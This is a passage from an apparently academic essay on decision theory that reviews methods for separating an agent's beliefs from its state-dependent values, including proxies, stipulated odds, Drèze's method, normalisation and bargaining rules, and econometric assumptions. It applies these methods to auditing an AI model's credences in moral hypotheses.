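Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, instead looks for a second uncertain event that the agent doesn't care about. The example reverses the roles in Aumann's story. A woman's husband is paralysed, and she thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering. Money would be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovered and they could enjoy it together, so under a scoring rule like Brier's she would report 90%. Now suppose he enters a drug trial without knowing it. She knows he has a 50% chance of receiving the drug, but not whether he got it.

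The analyst asks her to bet on whether he received the drug, once assuming he recovers and once assuming he doesn't. If he recovers, she no longer cares what he was given, so the prize is worth the same to her whether or not it was the drug. Money may still be worth much more to her if he recovers than if he stays paralysed, but neither bet requires her to compare those two cases.

Say her answers are 0.8 if he recovers and 0.4 if he stays paralysed. Her overall probability for the drug must be 0.5, and only one probability of recovery, $x$, makes the numbers agree:

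$$0.8x + 0.4(1-x) = 0.5, \qquad x = 0.25$$

This 25% includes her hope that the drug will work. She thinks there is a 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 chance that he received the placebo and recovers, and a 0.5 chance that he received the placebo. Her probability of recovery given the placebo is therefore 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, the same as her probability of recovery before she heard about the trial.

The method works for any *proxy*, or auxiliary event, that meets four conditions:

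- Once the agent knows the state, it has no stake in the proxy.
- Some outcome of the proxy, such as the placebo, leaves the agent's original belief as it was.
- The agent's overall probabilities for the proxy match publicly known ones.
- The agent's probabilities for the proxy differ enough from state to state to give a single solution.

Choices can be used to test the last condition if the first one holds. They can sometimes refute the other three, but never confirm them. Tsakas defends these assumptions by arguing that an analyst can choose the proxy to make them believable. They are then much easier to accept than the assumption that a wife is indifferent to her husband's recovery.

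The defence is convincing for the drug trial, but a proxy for value hypotheses is harder to find because no experiment can randomly alter which goal is worth pursuing. Tsakas also suggests using evidence from a source that may be worthless, such as a doctor who is either an expert or a charlatan, and this looks more promising. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a verdict comes from the panel, which is right three times out of four, or from a random draw between the two goals. The verdict names animal suffering. Models A, B and C should all put the probability that it came from the panel at 60% if hypothesis 1 is true and at one in three if hypothesis 2 is true, because these figures depend only on the coin and the panel's accuracy.

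The conditional bets are therefore the same for every model, so the method's result depends entirely on the overall probability that the panel was the source. If the auditor takes this to be 50%, the method gives a credence of 0.5 in hypothesis 1 for all three models, which is wrong for A. A thought the panel had a 62.5% chance of naming animal suffering and the random draw only 50%, so the verdict should raise its probability that the panel was the source to about 56%. Using 56%, the method correctly gives 0.75 for A. But the auditor can't learn A's probability from bets on the source, because C would also bet as if its probability were 56%, when it is actually 50%. The drug trial avoids this problem because the wife learns nothing that could change her probability from 50%.

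### What could settle the bet

A bet also needs someone who can decide who won. Mr Smith will find out whether the operation succeeded, but no one will settle whether only animal suffering matters. If a model expects a ticket on that claim never to be settled, it will pay nothing for it, whatever its credence.

The auditor could use the panel's verdict as a substitute. If a model agrees that the panel has a 3/4 chance of naming the right goal, its probability that the panel will name animal suffering is $0.25 + 0.5p$, where $p$ is its credence in hypothesis 1. With a constant prize, A would pay 0.625 credits for a ticket on that verdict and B would pay 0.5. From these prices, the auditor could calculate their credences in hypothesis 1, which are 0.75 for A and 0.5 for B.

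This measures a belief about experts, and inferring a belief about values from it is only as reliable as the assumed accuracy of the panel. If A thought the panel was right 60% of the time, it would pay 0.55, and the auditor would put A's credence at 0.6. Model D might expect the experts to favour animal suffering and pay 0.625 for the ticket. The auditor would then assign D a credence of 0.75 in a hypothesis that D is sure is false. Model C would also pay 0.625, because credits are worth most to C when hypothesis 1 is true, and the panel is more likely to favour animal suffering in that case.

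A scorer can also compare answers with one another, without deciding who is right. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, describes a method for questions whose true answer nobody can know, such as whether Picasso was the best painter of the twentieth century (Sandroni and Shmaya's example). Each respondent gives an opinion and predicts how many others will share it. An opinion scores well if it turns out to be more common than the respondents predicted, for example if 30% hold it when the prediction was 20%. People tend to take their own opinion as a sign that others share it, so they expect it to be more common than the rest of the group does. Honest answers therefore maximise the expected score, even for respondents who think they are in the minority, provided that the others are honest too.

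An auditor could use this method to ask many different AI systems whether their credence in hypothesis 1 is nearer to 50% or 75%. The systems would need opinions of their own, so a thousand copies of one model would not work. The method also does not solve the problem of the prize. If the other systems' answers are evidence about which goal is right, C will care more about its winnings when those answers support goal 1.

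A model could instead bet on what its own opinion will be after a long period of reflection, but then it could influence the result. Baccelli recounts an example from the economist Jacques Drèze, in which an archer stands to win $100 if he misses a target. He will accept the bet and miss on purpose, so we can't tell from his acceptance how good he thinks his aim is. Likewise, a model that bet on its future opinion would have a reason to reach the conclusion that wins the bet.

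## Asking the agent to suppose other odds

Bets fail on Model C because the value of its prize rises and falls with the stakes. An auditor can avoid prizes by asking how the model would divide its hours if each value hypothesis had a 50% chance of being correct. Any preference for one goal would then come from the weights. Model A would split its hours evenly, while B and C would still choose 75/25. The auditor can work out the model's credence by comparing this answer with the hours it actually chooses.

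### From stated odds to a credence

Let $q$ be the stated credence in hypothesis 1 and $p$ the model's own. While it supposes $q$, the model divides its hours in the ratio $q w_1 : (1-q) w_2$. Its actual hours are in the ratio $p w_1 : (1-p) w_2$. Dividing one ratio by the other removes the weights:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q} \cdot \frac{(x_1/x_2)_{\text{actual}}}{(x_1/x_2)_{\text{supposed}}}$$

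With $q = 0.5$, Model A's actual ratio is 3 and its supposed ratio is 1, so its odds on hypothesis 1 are three to one and its credence is 0.75. For B and C, both ratios are 3, so their odds are even and their credence is 0.5. The method therefore distinguishes A from C, which no bet could do.

Riedener uses the same idea to define credences in moral theories. Suppose someone is unsure whether only human welfare counts or only animal welfare does. They judge that if these theories had probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, causing a human some amount of pain would be as bad as causing an animal the same amount. Pain must then count for twice as much on the first theory as on the second, since 1/3 × 2 equals 2/3 × 1. They also judge that, as things stand, causing a human some amount of pain is as bad as causing an animal twice that amount. Since the animal's pain counts for half as much but there is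 twice as much of it, the two can be equally bad only if the person's credence in each theory is one half.

In another of Riedener's examples, someone wonders whether to become a vegan, which would raise animal welfare by one unit and lower human welfare by 0.6 units. One theory counts animal welfare as much as human welfare, and the other counts it half as much. The person's judgements when asked to suppose particular odds show that they value human welfare equally on both theories. They also think that causing two human deaths if the first theory is true is as bad as causing one if the second is, so their credences must be 1/3 and 2/3. Becoming a vegan is worth 0.4 on the first theory and −0.1 on the second, which averages to 1/15 when weighted by those credences. It is therefore the better option, even though it is worse on the theory they find more likely.

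It may be unclear what it means for a moral theory to have a probability of 1/3. Riedener suggests imagining that God chose the true theory with a device that depends on an unpredictable quantum event. David Lewis proposed that someone who knows the chance of an outcome should have a credence equal to that chance. If the person follows this principle, their answers about God's device reflect only their values.

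### Hypothetical lotteries

Economists developed the method for uncertainty about facts. In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) derive probabilities and state-dependent utilities together. They require the agent's actual preferences to be consistent with those it would have under a hypothetical probability distribution.

The analyst chooses the supposed odds arbitrarily, and *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (Karni and Mongin, 2000) points out that the resulting probabilities may therefore not be unique. Suppose a model chooses 75/25 both in the actual test and when told to assume even odds, but chooses 25/75 when told to assume that hypothesis 1 has a 25% chance. Its answer under even odds implies that its actual credence in hypothesis 1 is 0.5, while its answer under the 25% assumption implies 0.75. An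 analyst who asked only one of these questions would not notice the conflict.

Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, rule out such conflicts by also having the agent rank lotteries that specify both the prize and the state in which it arrives. A football fan might compare watching a match in the stadium with watching it on television, given a 15% chance of rain. The fan must also compare options with different odds of rain, such as sitting in the stadium when rain is certain and watching at home when sunshine is certain. If all these rankings satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, each prize in each state has one utility $u(x,s)$, whatever the odds.

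A consistency axiom then connects these rankings to actual preferences. If two options differ only in what happens in one state, the agent must rank them the same way in both settings, unless it has ruled that state out. The value $w(x,s)$ that the agent actually gives a prize in a state is then a multiple of its hypothetical utility, once the zero points match:

$$w(x,s) = c(s)\,u(x,s)$$

The numbers $c(s)$, rescaled to sum to 1, are the agent's probabilities. Model B has hypothetical weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and effective weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so both multiples are 0.5. Model A's hypothetical weights are equal, so its multiples are 0.75 and 0.25.

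Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane prove a similar theorem in *State-dependent utilities*, which is also the source of the dollar and yen example. They imagine an auxiliary experiment that determines both the prize and the state. Neither theorem needs a constant prize, so the credences they give can differ from those inferred from bets. Karni and Mongin note that this can happen even when an agent's preferences look the same in every state. It happens with Model C, whose credence is 0.75 when inferred from bets and 0.5 when inferred from stipulated odds.

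According to the published version of Karni and Schmeidler's *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences*, the probabilities are unique only among states in which some prizes are better than others. If nihilism is true, no prize is better than another, so this method can't reveal a model's credence in nihilism either.

Asking a model to suppose other odds does help when a hypothesis seems to have no influence on it, as Baccelli explains for states in general. Take a model that spends no time preserving beautiful landscapes. It may be certain that beauty doesn't matter, or it may not care about anything that would be at stake if beauty did matter. The auditor can ask it to suppose a 50% chance that beauty is what matters. If it then spends some time preserving landscapes, it had ruled the hypothesis out. If it still spends none, it doesn't care about what would be at stake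 if the hypothesis were true, and its credence remains unknown.

### Preferences that go beyond choices

Some of these questions compare two options that come with the same odds, and the agent has to say which it would choose if it believed those odds. Others compare options that come with different odds. No choice corresponds to these questions, because nobody acts on two conflicting sets of beliefs at once. Baccelli calls these comparisons impossible choices. Karni and Schmeidler concede that it is hard to imagine someone facing such a choice, but they think people can still make the comparison. They point out that a traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land is choosing between different chances of survival.

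Baccelli argues that if the agent cannot influence the events in question, any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices. The argument is simplest when two agents, like A and C, have different beliefs but make all the same choices, since observing more choices can't tell them apart. Even the usual assumption of a constant prize goes beyond choices, because it means that the agent is indifferent between having the prize in one state and having it in another, and no one can offer the agent that choice.

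In other cases an agent's choices do show that its utilities vary by state, but the utilities in different states may have too little in common for the choices to reveal its beliefs. Baccelli imagines someone who values $x$ dollars at $x$, $-x$, $\sqrt{x}$ or $-\sqrt{x}$, depending on which of four events occurs, and knows of no theorem that would recover this person's probabilities from ordinary choices.

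Earlier work fits this conclusion. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, list the ways economists have tried to identify probabilities when utility depends on the state, and find that most use information other than observable choices. In Tsakas's drug trial, the analyst also needs more than observable choices, and has to assume that the wife accepts the publicly known 50% chance that her husband received the drug.

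An auditor who stipulates odds is therefore no longer running a strictly behavioural test. The auditor can only ask a person what they would do under those odds, but can instruct an AI model to suppose them, let it allocate real hours and record the result. The auditor can infer a credence from those hours only if the model adopted the stated odds and kept its usual weights on its goals.

The consistency axiom does not guarantee that the weights stay the same, because it compares only options that differ under a single hypothesis. A model could satisfy it while weighting the goals three to one when it acts on its own beliefs and equally when it supposes other odds. With a credence of 0.5, this model would look exactly like Model A. Still, stable weights are easier to defend as an assumption than a constant prize. A weight is what is at stake if a hypothesis is correct, so a change in the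 hypothesis's probability gives the agent no reason to change the weight. The assumption could fail if a model answers hypothetical questions by a different process from the one that guides its work.

### Changing the odds instead of supposing them

Jacques Drèze developed a method that relies on real changes in probability. Drèze (2018) illustrates it with a sailor who plans to cross the Atlantic while a storm is building. The storm may miss the boat, cause minor damage or break the mast. The sailor can go alone or take a volunteer crew, who would make the mast less likely to break.

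Suppose that in a storm the mast breaks with probability 0.4 if the sailor sails alone and 0.1 if he has a crew. A decision theorist offers to improve his insurance payments. The improvement is worth $g_1$ to him if the mast holds and $g_2$ if it breaks, so in a storm its expected value is $0.6g_1 + 0.4g_2$ when he sails alone and $0.9g_1 + 0.1g_2$ when he has a crew. The theorist adjusts the payments until the sailor values the improvement equally in both cases. The two sums are then equal, so $g_1 = g_2$. The theorist has now found gains of equal value in two states without assuming that any prize is worth the same in both. She can use these gains to separate the sailor's probabilities from his utilities.

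The method works only for states whose probabilities the sailor can change. A crew can't affect whether a storm comes, so to compare a storm with no storm, Drèze uses a second source of variation, the probabilities in a weather office's forecast. In a survey of the field, Drèze and Rustichini likewise suggest using hypothetical preferences when the agent can't influence events.

Value hypotheses are such a case, because no action changes which value is correct. A model can reduce the number of animals that suffer, lobby the panel of experts or alter its own future opinions, but none of this affects whether only animal suffering matters. The probabilities in the two sums would therefore be identical, and the sums would be equal whatever $g_1$ and $g_2$ were. However, if the right goal is whatever people want, as in the off-switch game, a model could change that goal by changing people's wishes,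 though an auditor would have to let it do so.

Forecasts don't help either. To use the panel's verdict as Drèze uses the weather forecast, the auditor would have to supply the probability of each verdict, and that amounts to stipulating the model's credence. For example, if a model accepts that the panel is right three times out of four and that the panel has a 50% chance of naming animal suffering, the model's credence in hypothesis 1 has to be 0.5.

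### Telling a language model what to suppose

A language model will usually answer whatever an auditor tells it to suppose, but the test requires it to replace its own credence with the stated one. It might instead treat the stated odds as evidence, like a well-informed user's opinion, and combine them with what it already believes. If it treats them as likelihoods, it responds as Models A and B did to the panel's verdict, and its choices again depend only on the product of credence and weight. Karni and Schmeidler (1991) make the same point about updating on ordinary events in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*.

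A model that treats the supposed even odds as evidence keeps its 75/25 split, because even odds are neutral evidence. The auditor will then conclude that the model has a credence of 0.5 and weights of three to one, which is right for B and wrong for A. For such a model, the formula for $p$ gives 0.5 whatever its real credence is.

The table compares this mistake with two others. One version of Model A uses the average of its own credence and the stated one, and another ignores the instruction. The third column repeats the first question after the panel has named human illness, which lowers A's own credence to 0.5 and B's to 0.25.

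| | Told 50/50 | Told 25/75 | Told 50/50 after the verdict | Inferred credence in hypothesis 1 (first two questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, adopts the odds | 50/50 | 25/75 | 50/50 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Model B or C, adopts the odds | 75/25 | 50/50 | 75/25 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Model A, treats the odds as evidence | 75/25 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Model A, goes halfway | 62.5/37.5 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.64, 0.5 |
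| Model A, ignores the odds | 75/25 | 75/25 | 50/50 | 0.5, 0.25 |

These differences suggest several checks:

- Ask about several stated odds. A model that goes halfway gives a different credence each time, and one that ignores the instruction seems to have whatever credence the auditor stated. A model that treats the odds as evidence passes this check, because its answers match B's exactly.
- Give the model real evidence, then state the same odds again. A model that adopts the odds gives the same answer as before, while one that treats them as evidence moves from 75/25 to 50/50. The auditor must say that the odds already take the verdict into account, or a compliant model may reasonably update them. The evidence must also leave the weights alone.
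- Try other pairs of hypotheses. A model that is evenly split on one pair may be like B, but a credence of exactly 0.5 on every pair suggests that the model is treating the odds as evidence.
- Use a task in which the answer doesn't resemble the stated odds. A model might split its hours 50/50 just because the question mentions 50/50, and B would then look like A. In the earlier choice between one unit of progress at the laboratory and two at the clinic, A should switch to the laboratory when the stated chance of hypothesis 1 passes 2/3, and B and C when it passes 0.4.

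Model D needs a separate check. It is sure that both goals matter, so the auditor is asking it to suppose something it rejects. If it refuses and keeps to 75/25 at all odds, the first check will detect it. But it might accept the supposition and treat the two hypotheses as equally important. It would then answer exactly as A does, and the auditor would infer a credence of 0.75 even though D's split of hours doesn't come from doubt. The auditor should therefore first find out whether the model would give up any hours for the panel's report, since A, B and C would and D would not.

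## Decision rules under which credence and weight act differently

The tests above all assume that the model maximises expected value, but an agent that is unsure what matters could decide in other ways. Under some rules, its choices depend on its credences but not its weights, so a tester can use an ordinary choice to tell Model A from Model B, without bets or stipulated odds.

The differences are easiest to see when returns are linear, so that the fiftieth hour on a goal achieves as much as the first. Models A, B and D would then each spend all 100 hours on animal suffering if they maximised expected value.

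### My Favourite Theory

An agent that follows *My Favourite Theory* does whatever its most probable hypothesis recommends and ignores the others. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, thinks many people do this when they call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to act accordingly. Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, describes a lottery winner who could give money to a malaria charity or to relatives. Under a theory with a credence of 0.4, giving to the charity has a value of 1,000 and giving to relatives has a value of 10. Under a theory with a credence of 0.6, the values are 40 and 60. Giving to the charity has the higher expected value, 424 against 40, but an agent following My Favourite Theory would give the money to the relatives.

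Under this rule, Model A gives goal 1 all 100 hours because it assigns hypothesis 1 a higher probability. Model B assigns both hypotheses the same probability, and the higher stakes on goal 1 do not break the tie. In a version of the rule that MacAskill and colleagues attribute to Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, an agent with tied hypotheses must not follow the one it violated most recently. If B spends its first day on goal 1, it violates hypothesis 2, so it has to keep working on goal 1. An auditor who saw only the later days could not tell B from A.

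Evidence would distinguish A from B, because B switches to human illness after any evidence that favours goal 2, while A switches only if the evidence favours goal 2 by more than three to one. An auditor could therefore work out each model's credence by varying the strength of the evidence. But if A and B maximised expected value with linear returns, both would switch at three to one, and the switching point would give a ratio of effective weights instead of a credence.

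The auditor would also need to know how the model divides up its hypotheses. Suppose A splits its credence of 0.75 evenly over four views about which animals can suffer. Each view then has a credence of less than 0.19, so A's favourite theory is now hypothesis 2, at 0.25. MacAskill and colleagues consider this sensitivity to how hypotheses are divided a serious objection to the rule.

### Stakes set by a formula

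Another approach keeps the expected-value sum but calculates the weights from a formula. *Range normalisation* makes the gap between the best and worst options equal on every hypothesis. *Variance normalisation* does the same for the variance, the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord) defends variance normalisation as the best way to give equally probable theories equal influence.

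Range normalisation counts 100 hours on the right goal as 1 and no hours as 0, whatever the model's own weights were, so A and B now differ only in their credences. With linear returns, A gives everything to goal 1 and B is indifferent between all splits. With the logarithmic returns of the running example, and at least one hour on each goal so that there is a worst option, A would choose 75/25 and B 50/50. Variance normalisation gives the same results here because the two hypotheses are mirror images.

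The two formulas can disagree sharply in other cases. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine that Sophie has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism with upper and lower limits on value. Under range normalisation she must not lie to a murderer to save her family, because the lie counts as just as bad as the worst outcome on the utilitarian scale. An observer who wrongly assumed variance normalisation would conclude from her refusal that her credence in the ban was much higher than 1%.

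Normalisation can be broad or narrow. A broad version sets the weights once, using all the options the agent might face. The agent then behaves like any other expected-value maximiser with those weights, so its choices can't reveal that normalisation produced them. A narrow version recalculates the weights for each menu of options, which can be detected in the agent's choices. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that every narrow method can lead to cycles. Suppose three equally probable hypotheses rank three options as X, Y, Z; as Y, Z, X; and as Z, X, Y. When only two options are available, each hypothesis assigns a score of 1 to the better option and 0 to the worse, so the agent picks X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

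Adding a terrible option can also change a narrow normaliser's choice. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes a grant-maker who splits their credence between a theory that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

| Proposal | Value if all animals count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
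| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 |
| Painful research on rats | −50 | 0 |

With equal credences and only the first three proposals available, range normalisation ranks disease eradication first, at 0.7 against 0.5 for each of the others. Adding the rat research stretches the range on the first theory from 10 to 70, which shrinks the normalised differences between the other proposals on that theory. Cash transfers now beat disease eradication by about 0.93 to 0.91. An expected-value maximiser with fixed weights would never change its choice because of an added option that both theories rank below cash transfers.

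Gustafsson argues that nobody should use My Favourite Theory or either kind of narrow normalisation. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories and expects to hear an argument that will raise its credence in one of them to 0.6. It will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other. Under all three rules, the agent takes the risky option whichever theory the argument favours. Before the agent hears the argument, the expected value of this plan is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on each theory, less than the 4 from always choosing the safe option. This is a good reason not to design an agent to use these rules, but a trained model might still use one.

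### Bargaining between hypotheses

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also explore a rule, based on John Nash's bargaining solution, that treats the hypotheses as negotiators over what the agent will do, with credence as bargaining power. For each option, the agent calculates each hypothesis's gain over a *disagreement point*, which stands for what would happen without a deal. It raises each gain to the power of its credence in that hypothesis, multiplies the results, and chooses the option with the largest product.

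Suppose that without a deal neither goal gets any hours. With linear returns, the gains are $w_1 x_1$ and $w_2 x_2$, and the product is

$$(w_1 x_1)^{p}\,(w_2 x_2)^{1-p} = w_1^{\,p}\, w_2^{\,1-p} \cdot x_1^{\,p}\, x_2^{\,1-p}$$

The weights only multiply the product by a constant, so they do not affect which split is best. Taking logarithms of the rest gives $p \ln x_1 + (1-p) \ln x_2$. This is the sum from the running example, with credences in place of effective weights, so the solution is $x_1 = 100p$. Model A chooses 75/25 and Model B chooses 50/50. Model D has only one hypothesis, so it gives goal 1 all 100 hours.

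| Rule, with linear returns | Model A | Model B | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 100/0 | 100/0 | 100/0 |
| My Favourite Theory | 100/0 | 100/0 or 0/100 | 100/0 |
| Range or variance normalisation | 100/0 | any split | 100/0 |
| Nash bargaining | 75/25 | 50/50 | 100/0 |

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) defends a related rule that gives each theory a share of the agent's resources equal to its credence and then lets the theories trade. In the paper's example, Jane has 60% credence in a theory on which deworming pills do five times as much good per dollar as soup kitchens, and 40% in one on which the reverse is true. If the two theories are put on a common scale, maximising expected value would send all her money to deworming. Under the proposed rule she splits it 60/40, because no trade would benefit both theories.

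The split also depends on the disagreement point, which is what each goal would get without a deal. If goals 1 and 2 would get $d_1$ and $d_2$ hours, goal 1 ends up with $d_1 + p(100 - d_1 - d_2)$. Model B would choose 75/25 if goal 1 were guaranteed 50 hours and goal 2 none. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the negotiation is only a metaphor, so there may be no fact about what would happen without a deal. An auditor would have to find out which disagreement point the model uses, if any.

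### Credences without exact values

Models A and B have exact credences. Another model might treat any credence in hypothesis 1 between 0.6 and 0.8 as reasonable, without settling on one. Economists call this *ambiguity*. A cautious agent can respond by judging each option by its lowest expected value over that range.

Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, a preprint from Bielefeld University, studies a wider family of rules called *dual-self expected utility*, which allows for optimism as well as caution. The agent has a collection $\mathcal{P}$ of sets of probabilities. It finds an option's lowest expected utility within each set, then takes the highest of these results:

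$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\; \min_{p \in P}\; \sum_s p_s\, u_s(f_s)$$

Here $f_s$ is what option $f$ yields in state $s$, and $u_s$ is the agent's utility function in that state. Mononen proves that choices identify both the overall range of probabilities and the state-dependent utilities if the uncertainty is *full-dimensional*, meaning that the range leaves the relative likelihood of every pair of states open and extends in every possible direction. With two hypotheses, any range wider than a single point is enough. With three, it is not enough for two credences to vary while the third stays at exactly one third.

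The reason lies in the substitution from the original proof, which multiplies each credence by some factor and divides the matching weight by the same factor. The new credences must sum to 1. For Model A, the factors $m_1$ and $m_2$ only have to satisfy $0.75m_1 + 0.25m_2 = 1$. One solution is 2/3 and 2, which turns A into B. If the credence can be anything from 0.6 to 0.8, the same factors must work at both ends of the range:

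$$0.6m_1 + 0.4m_2 = 1, \qquad 0.8m_1 + 0.2m_2 = 1$$

The only solution is $m_1 = m_2 = 1$, which changes nothing. Mononen therefore calls expected utility a "knife-edge case". The credences and weights can be exchanged only when the range is a single point.

Credence and weight affect the trades a cautious agent will accept in different ways. Suppose a cautious version of A has equal weights and credences from 0.6 to 0.8, and a cautious version of B has weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and credences from 1/3 to 4/7. Both value a unit of progress on goal 1 at either 1.5 or 4 units on goal 2, depending on which hypothesis has the worse outcome. The rate changes where the two outcomes are equally good. This happens for A when both goals have made equal progress, and for B when goal 2 has made three times as much progress as goal 1, since 1.5 × 1 equals 0.5 × 3. An auditor who finds this point learns the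 ratio of the weights and can then calculate the credences from the two rates.

Mononen also argues that the identification theorems behind Drèze's method from the sailor example are incorrect. A set can contain probabilities that never affect a choice, so an analyst has to look for the smallest set that fits, which Drèze did not do. Even with that correction, the theorem helps only if the model responds to ambiguity in one of these ways. A model that averaged over its range would maximise expected value. So would a model that developers had successfully trained to do so, which makes it likely that an AI system would fall into the knife-edge case.

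### Inferring the rule and the credence together

All these inferences depend on knowing the AI's decision rule. Tsakas describes identifying beliefs as essentially a problem of specifying the right model. If the AI bargains and returns are linear, a 75/25 split shows a credence of 0.75. If it maximises expected value and returns are logarithmic, the same split shows only that its effective weights are in the ratio three to one. Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar problem when the agent's rationality is unknown.

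An auditor can rule out some combinations by changing the stakes. Suppose the clinic in the earlier choice between the laboratory and the clinic offers four units of progress instead of two. Models A and B both switch to the clinic if they maximise expected value. Under My Favourite Theory or narrow normalisation, A stays with the laboratory however much the clinic offers. If A bargains and can randomise, it chooses the laboratory 75% of the time at any stakes. A noisy expected-value maximiser might also choose the laboratory about 75% of the time at first, but would choose it less often as the clinic's offer increased.

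Raising the stakes does not always distinguish an expected-value maximiser from a bargainer. If the maximiser has logarithmic returns and the bargainer has linear returns, they can rank all sure splits in the same order, and doubling what an hour achieves changes neither one's choice. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* shows more generally that any outcome that no theory could improve on without loss to another also maximises some weighted sum of the theories' values. A single bargained outcome is therefore always consistent with expected-value maximisation.

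Gambles can separate these two models. The auditor can offer the AI a choice between a sure 75/25 split of the hours and a coin toss between 90/10 and 60/40, which gives each goal the same hours on average. The bargainer is indifferent, because it averages the hours before taking logarithms. The expected-value maximiser prefers the sure split, which is worth about 4.04 to it, against 3.97 for the toss. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this indifference against bargaining, since people who like to split their donations would probably not be as happy to toss a coin for the whole sum. A bargainer with diminishing returns would also prefer the sure split, so the auditor should first measure returns with gambles that affect only one goal.

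Another test is to combine decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine that Jenny has equal credence in two theories and faces two choices, one with much higher stakes under the first theory and the other with much higher stakes under the second. If she bargains over the choices separately, she tosses a coin for each, but if she bargains over them together, she follows each theory on the choice where its stakes are higher. An expected-value maximiser with equal weights would reach that compromise whether it considered the choices separately or together.

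An auditor who established that a model bargains still could not tell from its choices whether its bargaining power comes from credence. Model B would choose 75/25 if each hypothesis's bargaining power were its effective weight. The same problem arises with My Favourite Theory, because an agent could follow the hypothesis with the largest effective weight instead of the largest credence. It also arises with ambiguity. A model with an exact credence of 0.7 in hypothesis 1 might act on 0.6 when that hypothesis has the better outcome and on 0.8 when it has the worse one. It would then make the same choices as a cautious model with a range from 0.6 to 0.8.

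A language model may not have a fixed rule. In one prompt from *MET* (2026), a model must choose its approach to moral uncertainty for each situation, from a list that includes choosing the most probable answer, maximising expected value and minimising harm. If a model changed rules between situations, an auditor who pooled its choices could infer a credence the model never had. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested models' moral trade-offs against three probabilistic models of consistent choice and found that most sets of choices gave weak or unstable rankings. An auditor would need to present each choice many times before treating a cycle as a sign of narrow normalisation.

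## Fixing beliefs from outside: what econometricians assume

Economists who study real people usually have to work with whatever choices those people happened to make. They therefore tend to fix either the beliefs or the tastes using information from elsewhere, and infer the other from the choices. The same step would work in the running example. Write $r$ for the ratio of the weights, $w_1/w_2$. If a model maximises expected value and divides its hours 75/25, its credence $p$ in hypothesis 1 has to satisfy

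$$\frac{p}{1-p} \cdot r = 3$$

An auditor who learns either $p$ or $r$ can work out the other. Economists get this information from measured frequencies, the rules of a game, surveys and market prices. For a claim such as "only animal suffering matters", most of these sources are missing or much harder to check.

### Rational expectations

The most common assumption is *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. John Rust used it in a 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who decided when to replace bus engines in Madison, Wisconsin. Zurcher's timing depended on how quickly he expected the buses to build up mileage and how costly he thought it was to run an old engine. Rust estimated the growth in mileage from odometer readings, assumed that Zurcher expected the same growth, and inferred the costs from when he replaced engines.

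In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) formally assume that people's beliefs are correct, then treat those beliefs as known because they can be estimated from the data. Identifying the utilities still requires further assumptions, as in inverse reinforcement learning. They also explain why correct beliefs are hard to take for granted. Someone who always takes the action that looks best never sees what other actions would have led to, so experience can't correct their beliefs about those actions. They can learn the missing probabilities from other people in the same position only if some of those people choose differently for unrelated reasons.

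Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, objects that people who try to learn the true probabilities face the same problems as economists, who often fail to solve them. Labour economists disagree about how much schooling raises earnings, yet their models may assume that teenagers know. A wrong assumption about what people believe can lead a researcher to a wrong conclusion about what they want. For example, if teenagers ignore their own ability when they predict their earnings, a researcher who assumes that they take it into account may conclude that they don't care about earnings.

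Nobody has a record of how often animal suffering has turned out to be the only thing that matters, so an auditor has no frequency to use. The auditor could instead use a credence that seems reasonable, perhaps taken from a survey of moral philosophers. If that credence is 0.6 for hypothesis 1, the auditor would conclude that the model's weights are two to one, since 0.6/0.4 × 2 = 3. But if the model's own credence is 0.5, its weights are actually three to one. Both answers fit the model's hours perfectly, so the auditor can't detect the mistake from the hours.

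Some economists only partly assume that beliefs are correct. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reviews a method for studying firms that may misjudge their rivals. The method requires a variable that affects a firm's beliefs about its rival but not the firm's own payoffs, and reliable estimates of those beliefs at two values of the variable. Researchers can then work out the firm's beliefs and payoffs everywhere else. Researchers who applied the method found that Burger King's beliefs were biased, and that assuming they were unbiased would have made competition seem less important than it was.

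Evidence about value hypotheses could serve as this variable, because it can change a model's credence without changing its weights. In the running example, the auditor would need to know the credence at only one moment, but would have to learn it from something other than the model's choices. If the credence was 0.5 when the model chose 75/25, the weights are three to one, and a later move to 50/50 means the credence has fallen to 0.25.

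### Known payoffs: the tennis servers

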